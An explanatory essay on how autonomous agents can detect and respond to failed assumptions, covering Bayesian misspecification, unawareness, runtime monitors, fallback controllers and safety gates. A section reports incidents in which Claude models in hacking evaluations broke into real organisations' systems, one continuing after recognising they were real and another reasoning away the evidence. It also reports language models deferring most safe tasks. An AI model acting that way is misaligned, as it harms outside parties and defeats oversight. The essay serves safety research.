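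Consistency also depends on the observations being independent. The alternating coin lands heads exactly half the time, so a test that only checks the share of heads will accept it as fair even after a million flips. The test assumes that the flips are independent, and that assumption has failed.

### Failures without a trace

Some failures look the same as normal operation until the harm occurs. A contractor who plans to do the work and one who plans to disappear with the deposit may send the same emails, quote the same price and ask for the same payment. No detector with only this information can tell the two contractors apart before the deposit is lost.

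Knowing which assumption to watch isn't enough to detect this kind of failure. The customer may know that the plan depends on the contractor's honesty, and the emails will still look the same. The knowledge helps only if it leads the customer to look for other evidence, such as references from earlier clients. Some other failures can be detected without knowing which assumption to watch.

### Watching consequences instead of causes

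The argument requires grounds for a guarantee, which can come from knowing a whole class of departures from normal operation. For example, the distance τ covers every failure far enough from normal operation, even if no one has identified those failures individually. The grounds can also come from knowing which quantity would change if something harmful happened.

The casino cares whether its coin is fair because customers could profit from a pattern, so it can watch how much they win. A customer who has noticed the alternation will win nearly every bet, and so will one who has noticed the repeated pairs or the digits of π, so the casino can detect these patterns without having thought to count switches. With a fair coin, the chance of winning any ten particular bets is only 1 in 1,024. The casino won't detect a pattern that nobody exploits, but it won't lose money to it either. The drawback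 is that detection comes after some of the losses. By the time a customer has won ten times in a row, the casino has paid out ten times, and a customer who stakes a fortune on the first flip does the damage before there is anything to count. Tracking a deployed model's average loss works the same way, with errors in place of winnings.

A plan also predicts its own intermediate results, or milestones. Suppose a museum's agent has to copy 12,000 photographs to a new server between ten in the evening and six in the morning, and then delete the originals. It plans to copy 1,500 an hour, so there should be 3,000 on the new server at midnight, but it counts only 1,900. The cause could be a failing disk, an expired password, a backup job that shares the connection, or something nobody at the museum has heard of. The count reveals the problem in every case, though it doesn't identify the cause. McCarthy's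 reasoner assumed that an action would succeed unless something prevented it, and a milestone check tests whether something did.

A check can catch only the problems that affect what it measures. If the agent restarted at eleven and copied 1,100 photographs a second time, a count of files would give 3,000 and miss the shortfall. Comparing 50 random copies with the originals would catch widespread damage, but if 2% of the copies are corrupt, there is a 36% chance that all 50 will be fine. A check of the files will also miss a change that affects something else, such as a setting on the new server that makes private photographs public.

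The timing of the check matters just as much. If the connection fails at five past ten, the midnight count comes almost two hours later. Counting every ten minutes would shorten the delay, but it would also produce more false alarms because copying speeds vary. If the agent deletes each original as soon as it has copied it, thousands of originals will be gone by midnight. Checking the copies is useful only before the agent deletes the originals. When the first action does the harm, such as sending a confidential letter to the wrong person, no milestone comes early enough.

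A milestone check is still a detector in the argument's sense, and some departures leave its output unchanged. But its designer has some reason to think many of these departures are harmless, because the check is based on what the plan is supposed to achieve. If all 12,000 photographs are intact, in the right place and on time, nothing has prevented the move. The designer doesn't have to know which assumptions might fail, but does have to know what counts as success and be able to observe it in time. At the museum, the private photographs became public because nobody had specified that a successful move would keep them private.

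## Can an agent discover an assumption it did not know it was making?

An agent that learns from experience might not find gaps like the museum's missing privacy condition by itself, because Bayes' rule, the standard account of how to learn from evidence, only moves probability between hypotheses the agent already has.

### Learning when every model is wrong

Suppose an agent sends one request a day to a booking service. The service fails every Sunday, when its owners carry out maintenance, and works on the other six days. The agent considers only two models. In one, each request has a 90% chance of success whatever the day, and in the other the chance is 70%. It starts by giving both models the same probability. Each week, six successes and one failure multiply the odds in favour of the 90% model by

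(0.9/0.7)⁶ × (0.1/0.3) ≈ 1.5

After 20 weeks, the odds are about 3,600 to 1. The agent's probabilities still add up to one, and it is almost certain of a model in which Sunday is like any other day.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, set out the general rule. Let q be the true distribution of the data and p(y | θ) the distribution according to model θ. The model's distance from the truth is its Kullback–Leibler divergence rate:

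d(θ) = lim (n → ∞) of (1/n) E[log(q(y₁, …, yₙ) / p(y₁, …, yₙ | θ))]

After n observations, the model's probability is roughly

p(θ | y₁, …, yₙ) ≈ p(θ) exp(−n(d(θ) − d*))

where d* is the smallest distance among the models the agent considers. For the booking service, the distances are about 0.42 for the 90% model and 0.48 for the 70% model. Only the difference of 0.06 affects the agent's probabilities. The 0.42, which measures how badly even the better model fits, cancels out. The agent could therefore be just as confident if both models were far worse.

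*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that, under certain conditions, probability gathers near the models closest to the truth. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that when several models are equally close, the agent's beliefs need not settle down. Suppose a tool sends half of its requests to each of two servers, and the agent's two models put the first server's share at 40% and 60%. Both models are equally wrong, but after 1,000 requests one server will typically be ahead by about 32 by chance, which gives odds of 1.5³², or about 430,000 to 1, for one model over the other.

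This also happens in published research. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) uses this effect to explain why Bayesian methods report spuriously high probabilities for evolutionary trees. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar overconfidence in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where other measures of fit show no large difference between the models. Probability does not always move towards the closest model, either. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) simulated data with noise that varied in size, while the models assumed constant noise. As the amount of data grew, the probability moved to worse and worse models.

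### A hypothesis for everything else

The agent could add the hypothesis that none of its models is right, which philosophers call a catch-all. But to update the catch-all's probability, the agent has to know how probable the data would be if it were true, and the catch-all makes no specific prediction. Suppose the agent treats success and failure as equally probable under the catch-all. Any particular week of outcomes then has a probability of 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%, while the 90% model gives the actual week, with six successes and one failure, a probability of 0.9⁶ × 0.1, or about 5.3%. Each week therefore reduces the catch-all's probability relative to the 90% model's by a factor of almost 7, although the catch-all is the only true hypothesis of the three.

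Most philosophers who have written about catch-alls consider them defective because there is no principled way to choose their probability. Some therefore let an agent assign probabilities only to the possibilities it has in mind. De Canson defends catch-alls in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. Her example is someone who has received a wrapped book, thinks it must be a novel or poems, and has never heard of short stories. On her view, short stories were part of the catch-all from the start, and learning about them lets the person distinguish them from the rest of it. The catch-all thus gives the new possibility a place in the person's beliefs, but something else still has to bring it to mind.

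A catch-all can still make an agent more careful. Karni and Vierø (2014) model someone who expects to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine, and who has beliefs about how likely this is and assigns a value to those consequences. The museum's agent could use such a catch-all as a reason to keep the original photographs for another month, although it would not know what to look for in that time.

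### Checking the model from outside

Gelman and Shalizi recommend a method that they trace to the statistician George Box (1980), among others. The analyst fits the model, uses it to simulate new data sets of the same size, and checks whether the real data look like the simulated ones. To make the comparison exact, the analyst chooses a test statistic and calculates how often the simulated data give a larger value than the real data. The analyst can reject a model this way without having a better one to replace it.

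For the booking service, let T be the number of Sundays with a failure. In 20 weeks simulated from the 90% model, about two Sundays have a failure, but in the real log all 20 do. The total number of failures would be a much weaker test statistic, because the model predicts 14 in 140 days, the log contains 20, and the model would produce at least 20 about 7% of the time. The check exposes the assumption only if somebody thinks to group the failures by weekday or tries many groupings.

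Gelman and Shalizi found a wrong assumption in their model of American elections in this way. The model let some states lean more Republican than others, but gave income the same effect on voting everywhere. When they plotted its predictions against survey results for each state, the two did not match. They then let the effect vary by state and learned that rich and poor people vote much more differently from each other in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, the improved model failed too, especially when they tried to estimate voting by ethnic group, and they had to extend it again.

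The method has drawbacks besides the need to choose T. With enough data, almost any model fails some check, so the analyst has to decide which failures matter. Statisticians also dispute whether these checks have enough power. An agent could run them automatically, but a person or program would still have to invent the replacement model.

### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Being unsure whether the service is down is different from never having thought of maintenance. Economists call the second condition unawareness. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) showed that the usual models of knowledge can't represent it properly. These models list all possible states of the world and treat an event, such as "the service is down", as the set of states in which it is true. An agent knows an event if it is true in every state the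 agent considers possible.

Dekel and colleagues require three things of unawareness:

- An agent that is unaware of an event does not know that the event is true, and does not know that it does not know.
- An agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event. It may know that it has overlooked something, but not what.
- An agent that is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

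Suppose the agent knows whatever is true in every state, as the usual models assume, and is unaware of maintenance. By the third requirement, it is unaware of its own unawareness. By the first requirement, applied to that unawareness, the agent does not know that it does not know it is unaware of maintenance. But by the second requirement, "the agent does not know that it is unaware of maintenance" is true in every state, so the agent must know it. This is a contradiction, so the agent can't be unaware of anything.

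Dropping the assumption that the agent knows whatever is true in every state does not help much. Suppose we assume only that the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. A statement that is true in every state follows from any other statement, so an agent that knows anything also knows every statement of this kind. Dekel and colleagues conclude that if such an agent is unaware of anything, it knows nothing.

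They trace the problem to using the same states as both the modeller's description of the world and the agent's. They suggest adding states as the agent sees them, in which "maintenance is under way" is neither true nor false. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, developed a more general model in which several agents can be unaware of different things. Philosophers have since questioned how much the original theorem rules out, partly because "aware" has several meanings.

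An agent with a fixed list of states can be unsure which state it is in, but its beliefs give no sign that the list is too short. An agent built on a language model, by contrast, has learned about maintenance windows from text and can discuss them when asked, but may not consider them while making a booking.

### When a new possibility comes into view

An agent that learns of a new possibility has to fit that possibility into its beliefs. Bayes' rule can't help, because it never raises a probability from zero. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes that the agent should lower the probabilities of the old possibilities while keeping their ratios the same. Suppose the agent attributes 75% of failed requests to the network and 25% to an overloaded server, and then learns that maintenance can also cause failures. If it now attributes 40% of failures to maintenance, the network's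 share falls to 45% and the overloaded server's to 15%, which is still three to one.

In one of their historical examples, a background assumption led to deaths. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but did not imagine that the bowls could help cause it.

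The theory gives no way to derive the 40%. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) shows that the remaining probabilities follow if the agent knows how probable the newly discovered outcomes of an action are and if the outcomes of different actions are statistically independent. Neither condition is safe to assume. For example, two bookings made through the same service will both fail during maintenance, so their outcomes are not independent.

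Keeping the ratios can also be wrong. Suppose the agent's log shows that 86% of requests succeed, and the agent blames the network for the other 14%. Learning about maintenance doesn't change the log, so the probability of success should stay at 86%, and the probability of maintenance should come out of the 14% alone. Reverse Bayesianism appears to require keeping the ratio of success to network faults at 86 to 14, which would lower the agent's estimate of success for no reason. Anna Mahtani published counterexamples of this kind in 2021. In *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024), Roussos responds that the agent must first revise its set of possibilities and only then extend its beliefs to the new set. If the agent decides that its old "network fault" meant "failure", it can split that possibility in two and leave the probability of success unchanged. Steele and Stefánsson examine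 the same problem in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. According to a talk abstract from Stockholm University, they conclude that the principle is "not generally fitting" and that only a more restricted version holds.

A discovery may also undermine much of what the agent believed before. Schipper (2025) shows that an agent with even slightly less than full confidence in its earlier probabilities may discard them when it becomes aware of something new. Discarding them seems right for an agent that learns its "test" account moves real money, because most of its judgements about what was safe depended on the account not being real.

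### Finding candidates for the watch list

Several methods look for assumptions that nobody has written down. Daikon, a tool by Michael Ernst and colleagues, does this by observing a working program. It records the values of the program's variables over many runs and checks them against a large set of possible patterns, such as "x is never negative" or "this list is always sorted". It discards every pattern that some run contradicts and reports the remaining ones that are unlikely to have held by chance. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (2001) reports that Daikon rediscovered the known invariants of a set of textbook programs and found useful ones in a C program that had none written down.

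If the booking agent's first runs had all been from Monday to Friday, a tool of this kind could report that the day was never a Sunday, and a monitor could raise an alarm on the first Sunday. But the tool might also report that every run took place in May. Normal runs show which conditions have always held, but not which of them the agent needs. Daikon also can't report anything about a variable that the log leaves out, or a type of pattern it isn't built to check.

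A simulation can separate harmful conditions from harmless ones because the agent is allowed to fail there. In *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020), Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic run a model of the system on many input signals and label each signal good or bad by whether the output meets its requirement. Their algorithm then searches for a short temporal logic formula that separates the good signals from the bad ones, choosing both the form of the formula and the numbers in it. For the bilge pump, the result might be that inflow never exceeds 5 litres a minute for more than 10 seconds. The formula would leave out the month because it makes no difference to the pump. It would also leave out weed in the outlet hose, unless the person who built the simulator had included it.

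Nobody can list everything a car may meet on the road, so Sanjit Seshia's *Introspective Environment Modeling* (2019) proposes analysing the car's own controller to derive conditions on the environment under which the controller is sure to work. The car's sensors must be able to monitor these conditions efficiently. A condition might limit how fast any object approaches, for example, without mentioning cyclists or deer. Seshia worked this out for a simplified version of the problem in temporal-logic planning. The analysis depends on the description of the controller and sensors, so it would miss a sensor fault that the description leaves out.

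A goal-driven autonomy agent predicts what it will observe after each action. When the observation differs, it looks for an explanation, such as a hidden event or a false belief about the starting situation, and can then revise its goals. *Learning Unknown Event Models* (Molineaux and Aha, 2014) extends this to events missing from the agent's model. Its agent, FoolMeTwice, builds a model of the event that surprised it, which significantly reduced the execution cost of its later plans in simulations. The booking agent could learn about Sundays this way after a few failed bookings. The approach doesn't help if the first surprise is itself the disaster, or if the agent's observations still match its predictions despite the failure.

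### Asking a language model

A language model can suggest assumptions before anything has gone wrong, without a log or a simulator. If asked what the museum's plan presupposes, it might well mention access permissions, because many people have written about failed file transfers. But a list of presuppositions can go on indefinitely, as McCarthy's rowboat example showed, and listing 200 conditions does not identify which ones to check. Someone also has to turn each condition into something a monitor can observe. If the same model wrote the plan, its list may omit the same conditions it overlooked when planning.

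Models can also accept a false premise that is in plain view. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 language models on questions they should have declined to answer, including some with false premises or outdated information. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at declining, on average. A carefully written prompt helped, but did not solve the problem. These were 2025 models answering questions. A newer model working as an agent has the advantage of being able to investigate, but it does not always do so, as the caption example from *Implicit Intelligence* showed.

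### Evaluations that reached real organisations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a much more serious case. Anthropic tests the hacking ability of its Claude models with exercises in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the environment. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

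The false assumption was therefore written down, but nothing checked it. It also supported an unwritten assumption. The prompt did not limit where the model could look for the text, which would have been harmless if every reachable system had belonged to the exercise.

The earliest incidents date to April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had been able to reach by the time of its report had not detected anything either.

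According to Anthropic, the three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it recognised | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, though in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise | Continued in all four |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Considered early on that its action would be a real attack if this were the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation | Continued and never reconsidered |
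| Internal research model (one run) | Assumed for most of the run that its targets were simulated, then concluded that one was real | Stopped |

Mythos 5 stated the correct hypothesis and then rejected it, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that the scene was staged. It interpreted later evidence to fit that belief. Bayes' rule helps explain why a false belief of this kind is hard to dislodge. Suppose a model starts out 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation. If each realistic detail is twice as probable on the real internet as in a simulation, ten independent details bring the odds to about even. But designers deliberately make these exercises realistic. If each detail is only 1.1 times as probable on the real internet, reaching even odds takes more than 70 details.

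Opus 4.7 failed differently in these four runs. It recognised the violation but carried on. A monitor that reported only whether the model had noticed would have counted the runs as successes.

Anthropic says the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. It also says this model went further than it should have before stopping. The account is Anthropic's own, and it bases its description of what the models recognised on the reasoning they wrote out. When Anthropic published the account, it was still discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

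Anthropic lists several precautions that might have prevented the incidents, including testing every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the runs. It also thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. That limit would have applied whether or not the models believed they were in a simulation.

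## What should the agent do when an alarm sounds?

In Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed in four runs that its target was real and carried on in all four. Detection is useful only if the agent responds well, and to do that it must first know how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose an assumption fails in 1 mission in 1,000, and the monitor detects 95% of failures but also raises a false alarm in 1% of missions where the assumption holds. There will then be 95 true alarms for every 999 false ones, so the probability that the assumption has failed, given an alarm, is about 9%.

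### When stopping is worth the cost

Let p be the probability that the assumption has failed, L the average loss if the agent continues after a failure, and C the cost of stopping. Continuing costs pL on average, while stopping costs C whether or not anything is wrong. The agent should therefore stop if

pL > C

After an alarm, p is about 0.087, so the agent should stop if L is more than about 11.5 times C. Without an alarm, p is about 1 in 20,000 rather than zero because the monitor misses 5% of failures, so the agent should stop only if L is more than about 20,000 times C.

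| Loss from continuing, as a multiple of the cost of stopping | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below about 11.5 | Continue despite the alarm |
| Between about 11.5 and 20,000 | Stop when the alarm sounds |
| Above about 20,000 | Don't proceed, even without an alarm |

L should include only the loss that stopping would prevent. A payment that has already gone out doesn't count, because halting the agent won't bring it back. L is also an average, because a plan sometimes succeeds even after an assumption has failed.

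If the agent can safely wait, it can check again before deciding. If a second monitor with the same power and false alarm rate also sounded, p would rise from 9% to about 90%, provided the two monitors' errors are independent. A second monitor that read the same faulty sensor as the first would raise p much less.

### What each response requires

Stopping is only one of the possible responses, and each has its own requirements.

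| Response | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Continue under a weaker guarantee | A guarantee that doesn't depend on the failed assumption |
| Replan | A corrected model of the world, and time to plan |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A verified controller that can still recover from the current state |
| Stop | A state in which doing nothing is safe, and a way to reach it |
| Ask a person | Someone who is available, understands the situation and answers in time |
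| Hand over control | Someone who can take over at once and knows a safe action |

The search drone could continue under a weaker guarantee. After a bad photo, it could finish the search and report that the person was not in any of the other cells. This result is useful only if the monitor can identify the bad cell.

Replanning requires more of the agent. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) describes a robot that detects a violated assumption about its environment and relaxes that assumption. An algorithm then suggests new skills that would let the robot complete its task under the relaxed assumption. Someone still has to implement those skills, so the robot may need another response in the meantime.

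### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s, and Sha explained it in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. An engineer has a slow sorting program with a proof of correctness and a fast one without a proof. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that the output is in order. If the fast program returns a wrong answer or misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the system always sorts correctly, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

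A machine in motion is harder to protect, because often nobody can check whether a steering command is correct. Sha's system therefore rejects a command only if it might take the machine to a state from which the simple controller could not stabilise it. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one derived from the Boeing 747, whose control laws had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

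In *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018), this range is an invariant set of the safe controller, a region of states that the machine never leaves once that controller has taken over. The safe controller must take over while the machine is still inside the set. *RSimplex* triggers the switch when the machine is about to leave the set, or when a monitor's estimate of how far the machine's behaviour departs from its model passes a threshold, as it might after damage to a wheel. The second trigger can act on a failed assumption while the machine is still well inside the set.

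### The distance needed to stop

Suppose a robot drives at 15 metres per second, its detector takes 0.5 seconds to notice a failure, and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s². It travels 7.5 metres before the alarm and another 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres while braking, so it needs 30 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 28 metres away when the assumption fails, the robot will hit it at about 4.5 metres per second, even though the alarm was correct and the brakes worked.

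Halving the detection delay would shorten the stopping distance by 3.75 metres. Slowing to 12 metres per second would shorten it by 9.6 metres, because the braking distance depends on the square of the speed. With only 20 metres of clear road ahead, the robot would have to stay below about 11.9 metres per second all the time, since the assumption could fail at any moment. A fallback therefore affects how the agent behaves before any alarm.

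### Keeping a way out open

A fixed speed limit works for braking on a straight road, but other fallbacks depend on where the robot is. A drone that lands when its camera fails must not be above a busy road when the failure happens. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) includes this requirement in the drone's planning. It uses model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again.

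Their controller computes two plans at every step. One pursues the task using the neural network that interprets camera images. The other, the fallback plan, leads to a recovery set, a region where the robot can stay safe without that network, such as the ground in a field. The fallback plan must work for every disturbance and every network error within stated limits. Both plans must begin with the same action, so that after taking it the robot can continue the task or, if the alarm sounds at the next step, follow the fallback plan.

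In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground where landing was unsafe. The new controller slowed the drone down and kept it able to land on the near side, and crossed only after finding a trajectory that could end safely on the far side. Another controller, which looked for a fallback only after the camera had failed, crash-landed in the strip. In a second simulation, the drone's vision failed while it was landing. The new controller aborted the landing and flew away, but the drone crashed under a controller that assumed its vision always worked.

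Sinha and colleagues gave the drone a perfect monitor in these simulations, and their safety proof also assumes that the alarm sounds no later than the first step at which the network's error exceeds its limit. A detector like CUSUM, which may need several observations to confirm a change, would not meet this condition without an extra margin in the plan. Raising the error limit allows larger network errors but makes the robot more cautious in normal operation, while lowering it triggers the fallback more often.

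To set the alarm threshold for a real detector, the team uses recorded runs in which the network's error exceeded its limit. With N such faults, the probability of missing a fault is at most

δ + 1/(N + 1) + D

Here δ is a risk level the engineer chooses, and D measures how much the faults in operation differ from the recorded ones. If D is zero and the engineer wants a total risk of at most 5%, the monitor needs at least 20 recorded faults, or it will have to sound all the time. The engineer needs records of similar faults but doesn't have to understand them. For a new kind of fault, D could be so large that the guarantee no longer limits the risk.

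An agent may have little time to respond to an alarm. In the team's simulation, an aircraft steered along the runway using a network trained on clear mornings. In each of 20 runs, rain began after 20 seconds, the network's estimates degraded immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway.

### Riding out a brief violation

Some violations end by themselves, and stopping for each one would waste time. Yang and Ozay's controller, for example, tolerates up to k missing measurements in every window of m. But an automatically generated controller may have no such tolerance if its specification is "if the assumption always holds, the guarantee always holds". A single violation makes the "if" part permanently false, so the specification then allows the controller to do anything, even if the assumption never fails again.

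Researchers have changed the specification in several ways to prevent this. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) constructs controllers that violate their safety guarantees only finitely many times if the safety assumptions are violated only finitely many times. Such a controller must recover, but it could make a thousand errors first. *Synthesizing robust systems* (2014) therefore requires recovery with as few errors as possible after a temporary violation. It also covers assumptions that something eventually happens, such as a door opening. If one of these fails, the controller must still fulfil as many of its guarantees as possible.

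Engineers can also weaken the assumption before building the controller. For example, they might assume that at most two of a sensor's last ten reports are missing, rather than that the sensor always reports. The controller then has to keep working when two reports are missing, and the monitor should sound an alarm only when a third is missing. If each report goes missing independently 1% of the time, at least one is missing in about 9.6% of ten-report windows, but three or more are missing in only about 1 in 8,800. However, the controller has to act more cautiously to be ready for missing reports, and for some tasks no controller can meet this stricter requirement.

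A robot can also revise its assumptions as it runs. In *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events* (Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit, 2014), the robot starts with a set of candidate assumptions and updates them when its observations contradict them. The controller also includes recovery moves so that, where possible, the robot keeps making progress after a violation.

### An agent that expects the worst

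An agent could also become cautious whenever it is about to do something new, without waiting for an alarm. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised agent that does this. The agent considers a set of world-models that predict the observations and rewards that follow from its actions, and it updates the models' probabilities by Bayes' rule. Starting with the most probable, it collects models until their total probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then picks the plan with the best worst case among them.

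Suppose the agent gives three models probabilities of 70%, 20% and 7%, and spreads the remaining 3% over many others. A familiar route brings a reward of 0.6 in all of them. A new shortcut brings 0.9 in the first model, 0.8 in the second and 0 in the third. With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models and takes the shortcut. With β = 0.95, it also considers the third and stays on the familiar route.

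Such an agent would explore too little to learn much, so it has a mentor, who may be a person or a program known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst case of zero.

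The main theorem concerns an event E that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. Let μ be the true world, and let μ_E be a world that is identical until E happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Until then, no observation can tell the two worlds apart. Earlier, indistinguishable worlds made detection impossible, as with the honest and dishonest contractors. Here they help, because the agent can't rule out μ_E. As long as μ_E is among the models it considers, causing E has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers. The probability that it never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

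1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

In this formula, w(μ) is the probability the agent initially gives to the true world, and c_E is the initial probability of μ_E divided by w(μ), so the denominator is the initial probability of μ_E. If that probability is one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% requires a β of 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter point out that the agent could start with a long period under the mentor's control, which would raise the probability it gives to the true world before it acted alone.

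Nobody has to describe E, which makes this result unusual. It does require several other things:

- The true world and the mentor's policy are among the models the agent considers.
- The rewards the agent actually receives stay above some fixed positive number.
- A program with limited time and memory could recognise E, even if nobody has written that program.
- To rule out E altogether, the mentor must also never cause it.

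The first requirement excludes the booking agent from the previous section, whose models all treated Sunday like any other day.

Pessimism also makes the agent less useful. The proof doesn't distinguish harmful events from harmless or welcome ones, so a delivery robot might not enter a new street until its mentor had. The agent can be computed only with very simple models. Cohen and Hutter prove that it eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero, but they don't show how soon. It can also do better than its mentor. If the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads brings twice the reward, the agent learns to choose heads more often.

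*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design and proves how quickly the agent learns. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it sees little to gain and a lot to lose from trying something new. A mentor takes over whenever the value the agent predicts for its best plan falls to −1 or below. If the plan otherwise brings a reward of 1 at every step, and a catastrophe would bring −L forever, the mentor takes over when the agent's probability of an immediate catastrophe reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 99, the threshold is 2%. This trigger is a version of the stopping rule, and L sets how much risk the agent accepts.

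Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. In the proof, a takeover starts at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. With γ = 0.99, a mentor chooses about 70% of the actions around the millionth step and about a quarter around the billionth. The share shrinks toward zero, but getting close would take far longer than a human mentor's career. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), which studies an agent that asks for help when unsure what a person would do, also names the continuing need for human oversight as a possible drawback.

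Handing control to a human mentor has an advantage over asking for approval. A person asked to approve an action has to recognise whether it is dangerous, which may be difficult if the danger lies many steps ahead. As Ebtekar and Cohen note, a mentor only has to know one safe action.

### Blocking, asking and undoing

Language-model agents act mostly through discrete tool calls, so other software can intervene before a call takes effect. ContrAgent blocks a single bad call and lets the agent try again. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter approach for robots whose plans come from an LLM.

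The task safety contract has three parts. Invariants must hold throughout the task, guards must hold before particular actions, and abort conditions must never come true. For a robot carrying hot coffee, an invariant might be that the cup stays upright, a guard that an adult is there to receive it, and an abort condition that a child comes within a metre. The monitor checks guards and abort conditions before each action, and invariants and abort conditions after it. Any violation halts the robot, and the monitor rejects every later action, so the planner can't override the halt.

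A language model can reason its way into dismissing an alarm. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its action might be a real attack, then concluded that it was in a simulation. A halt outside the model's control would have stayed in force regardless. But a halt that blocks every later action also blocks those that would make the situation safe. A robot that halts while holding a kettle over a table can't put the kettle down, so a permanent halt is suitable only where doing nothing is safe.

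Before the robot starts, SafeGate authorises the command, rejects it or defers to a person. It uses an LLM to list possible hazards and missing information, then applies fixed rules to make the decision. If the LLM finds a hazard for which the system has no template, SafeGate prompts the user to write one. Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with two LLMs that made the decision directly, and with two systems, SELP and RoboGuard, that check constraints and can't defer.

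| Method | Safe tasks authorised | Unsafe tasks authorised | Safe tasks deferred | Ambiguous tasks deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% | 48.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% | 79.5% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Can't defer | Can't defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Can't defer | Can't defer |

The two LLMs stopped every unsafe task, but they asked about so many safe ones that people would soon tire of answering. SafeGate asked far less often, perhaps too rarely. It deferred only 28.3% of the ambiguous tasks, though the benchmark's correct answer for these was to ask for more information. The team considers this selective, because the gate can resolve some ambiguities by structured reasoning, but says deferral needs further work.

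The team created the benchmark and the first hazard templates, which may have favoured SafeGate. The 230 benchmark tasks tested only the gate. The evidence for the halt comes from a few experiments with a real robot, for which the team reports no figures.

For agents that use software tools, undoing is often another option. How well it works depends on the action.

| Response | When it works | Main weakness |
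|---|---|---|
| Block the action | The monitor can judge it beforehand | A false alarm stops legitimate work |
| Pause for approval | A person can recognise a bad action and has time to answer | At a 9% chance of failure per alarm, most requests are unnecessary |
| Undo the action | The system has kept the old state, and nobody has acted on the new one | Some effects are permanent |

The stopping rule helps the agent choose between them. Suppose the assumption fails in 1 payment in 1,000, the agent uses the monitor from the start of this section, and asking a person costs $1 in time. If the agent can reverse a wrong payment for $5, it should proceed even after an alarm, because the expected loss is only about 43 cents. For an irreversible payment of $5,000, the expected loss is about $434 after an alarm and about 25 cents without one, so the agent should ask only after an alarm. For an irreversible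 payment of $50,000, the expected loss is about $2.50 even without an alarm, so the agent should always ask.

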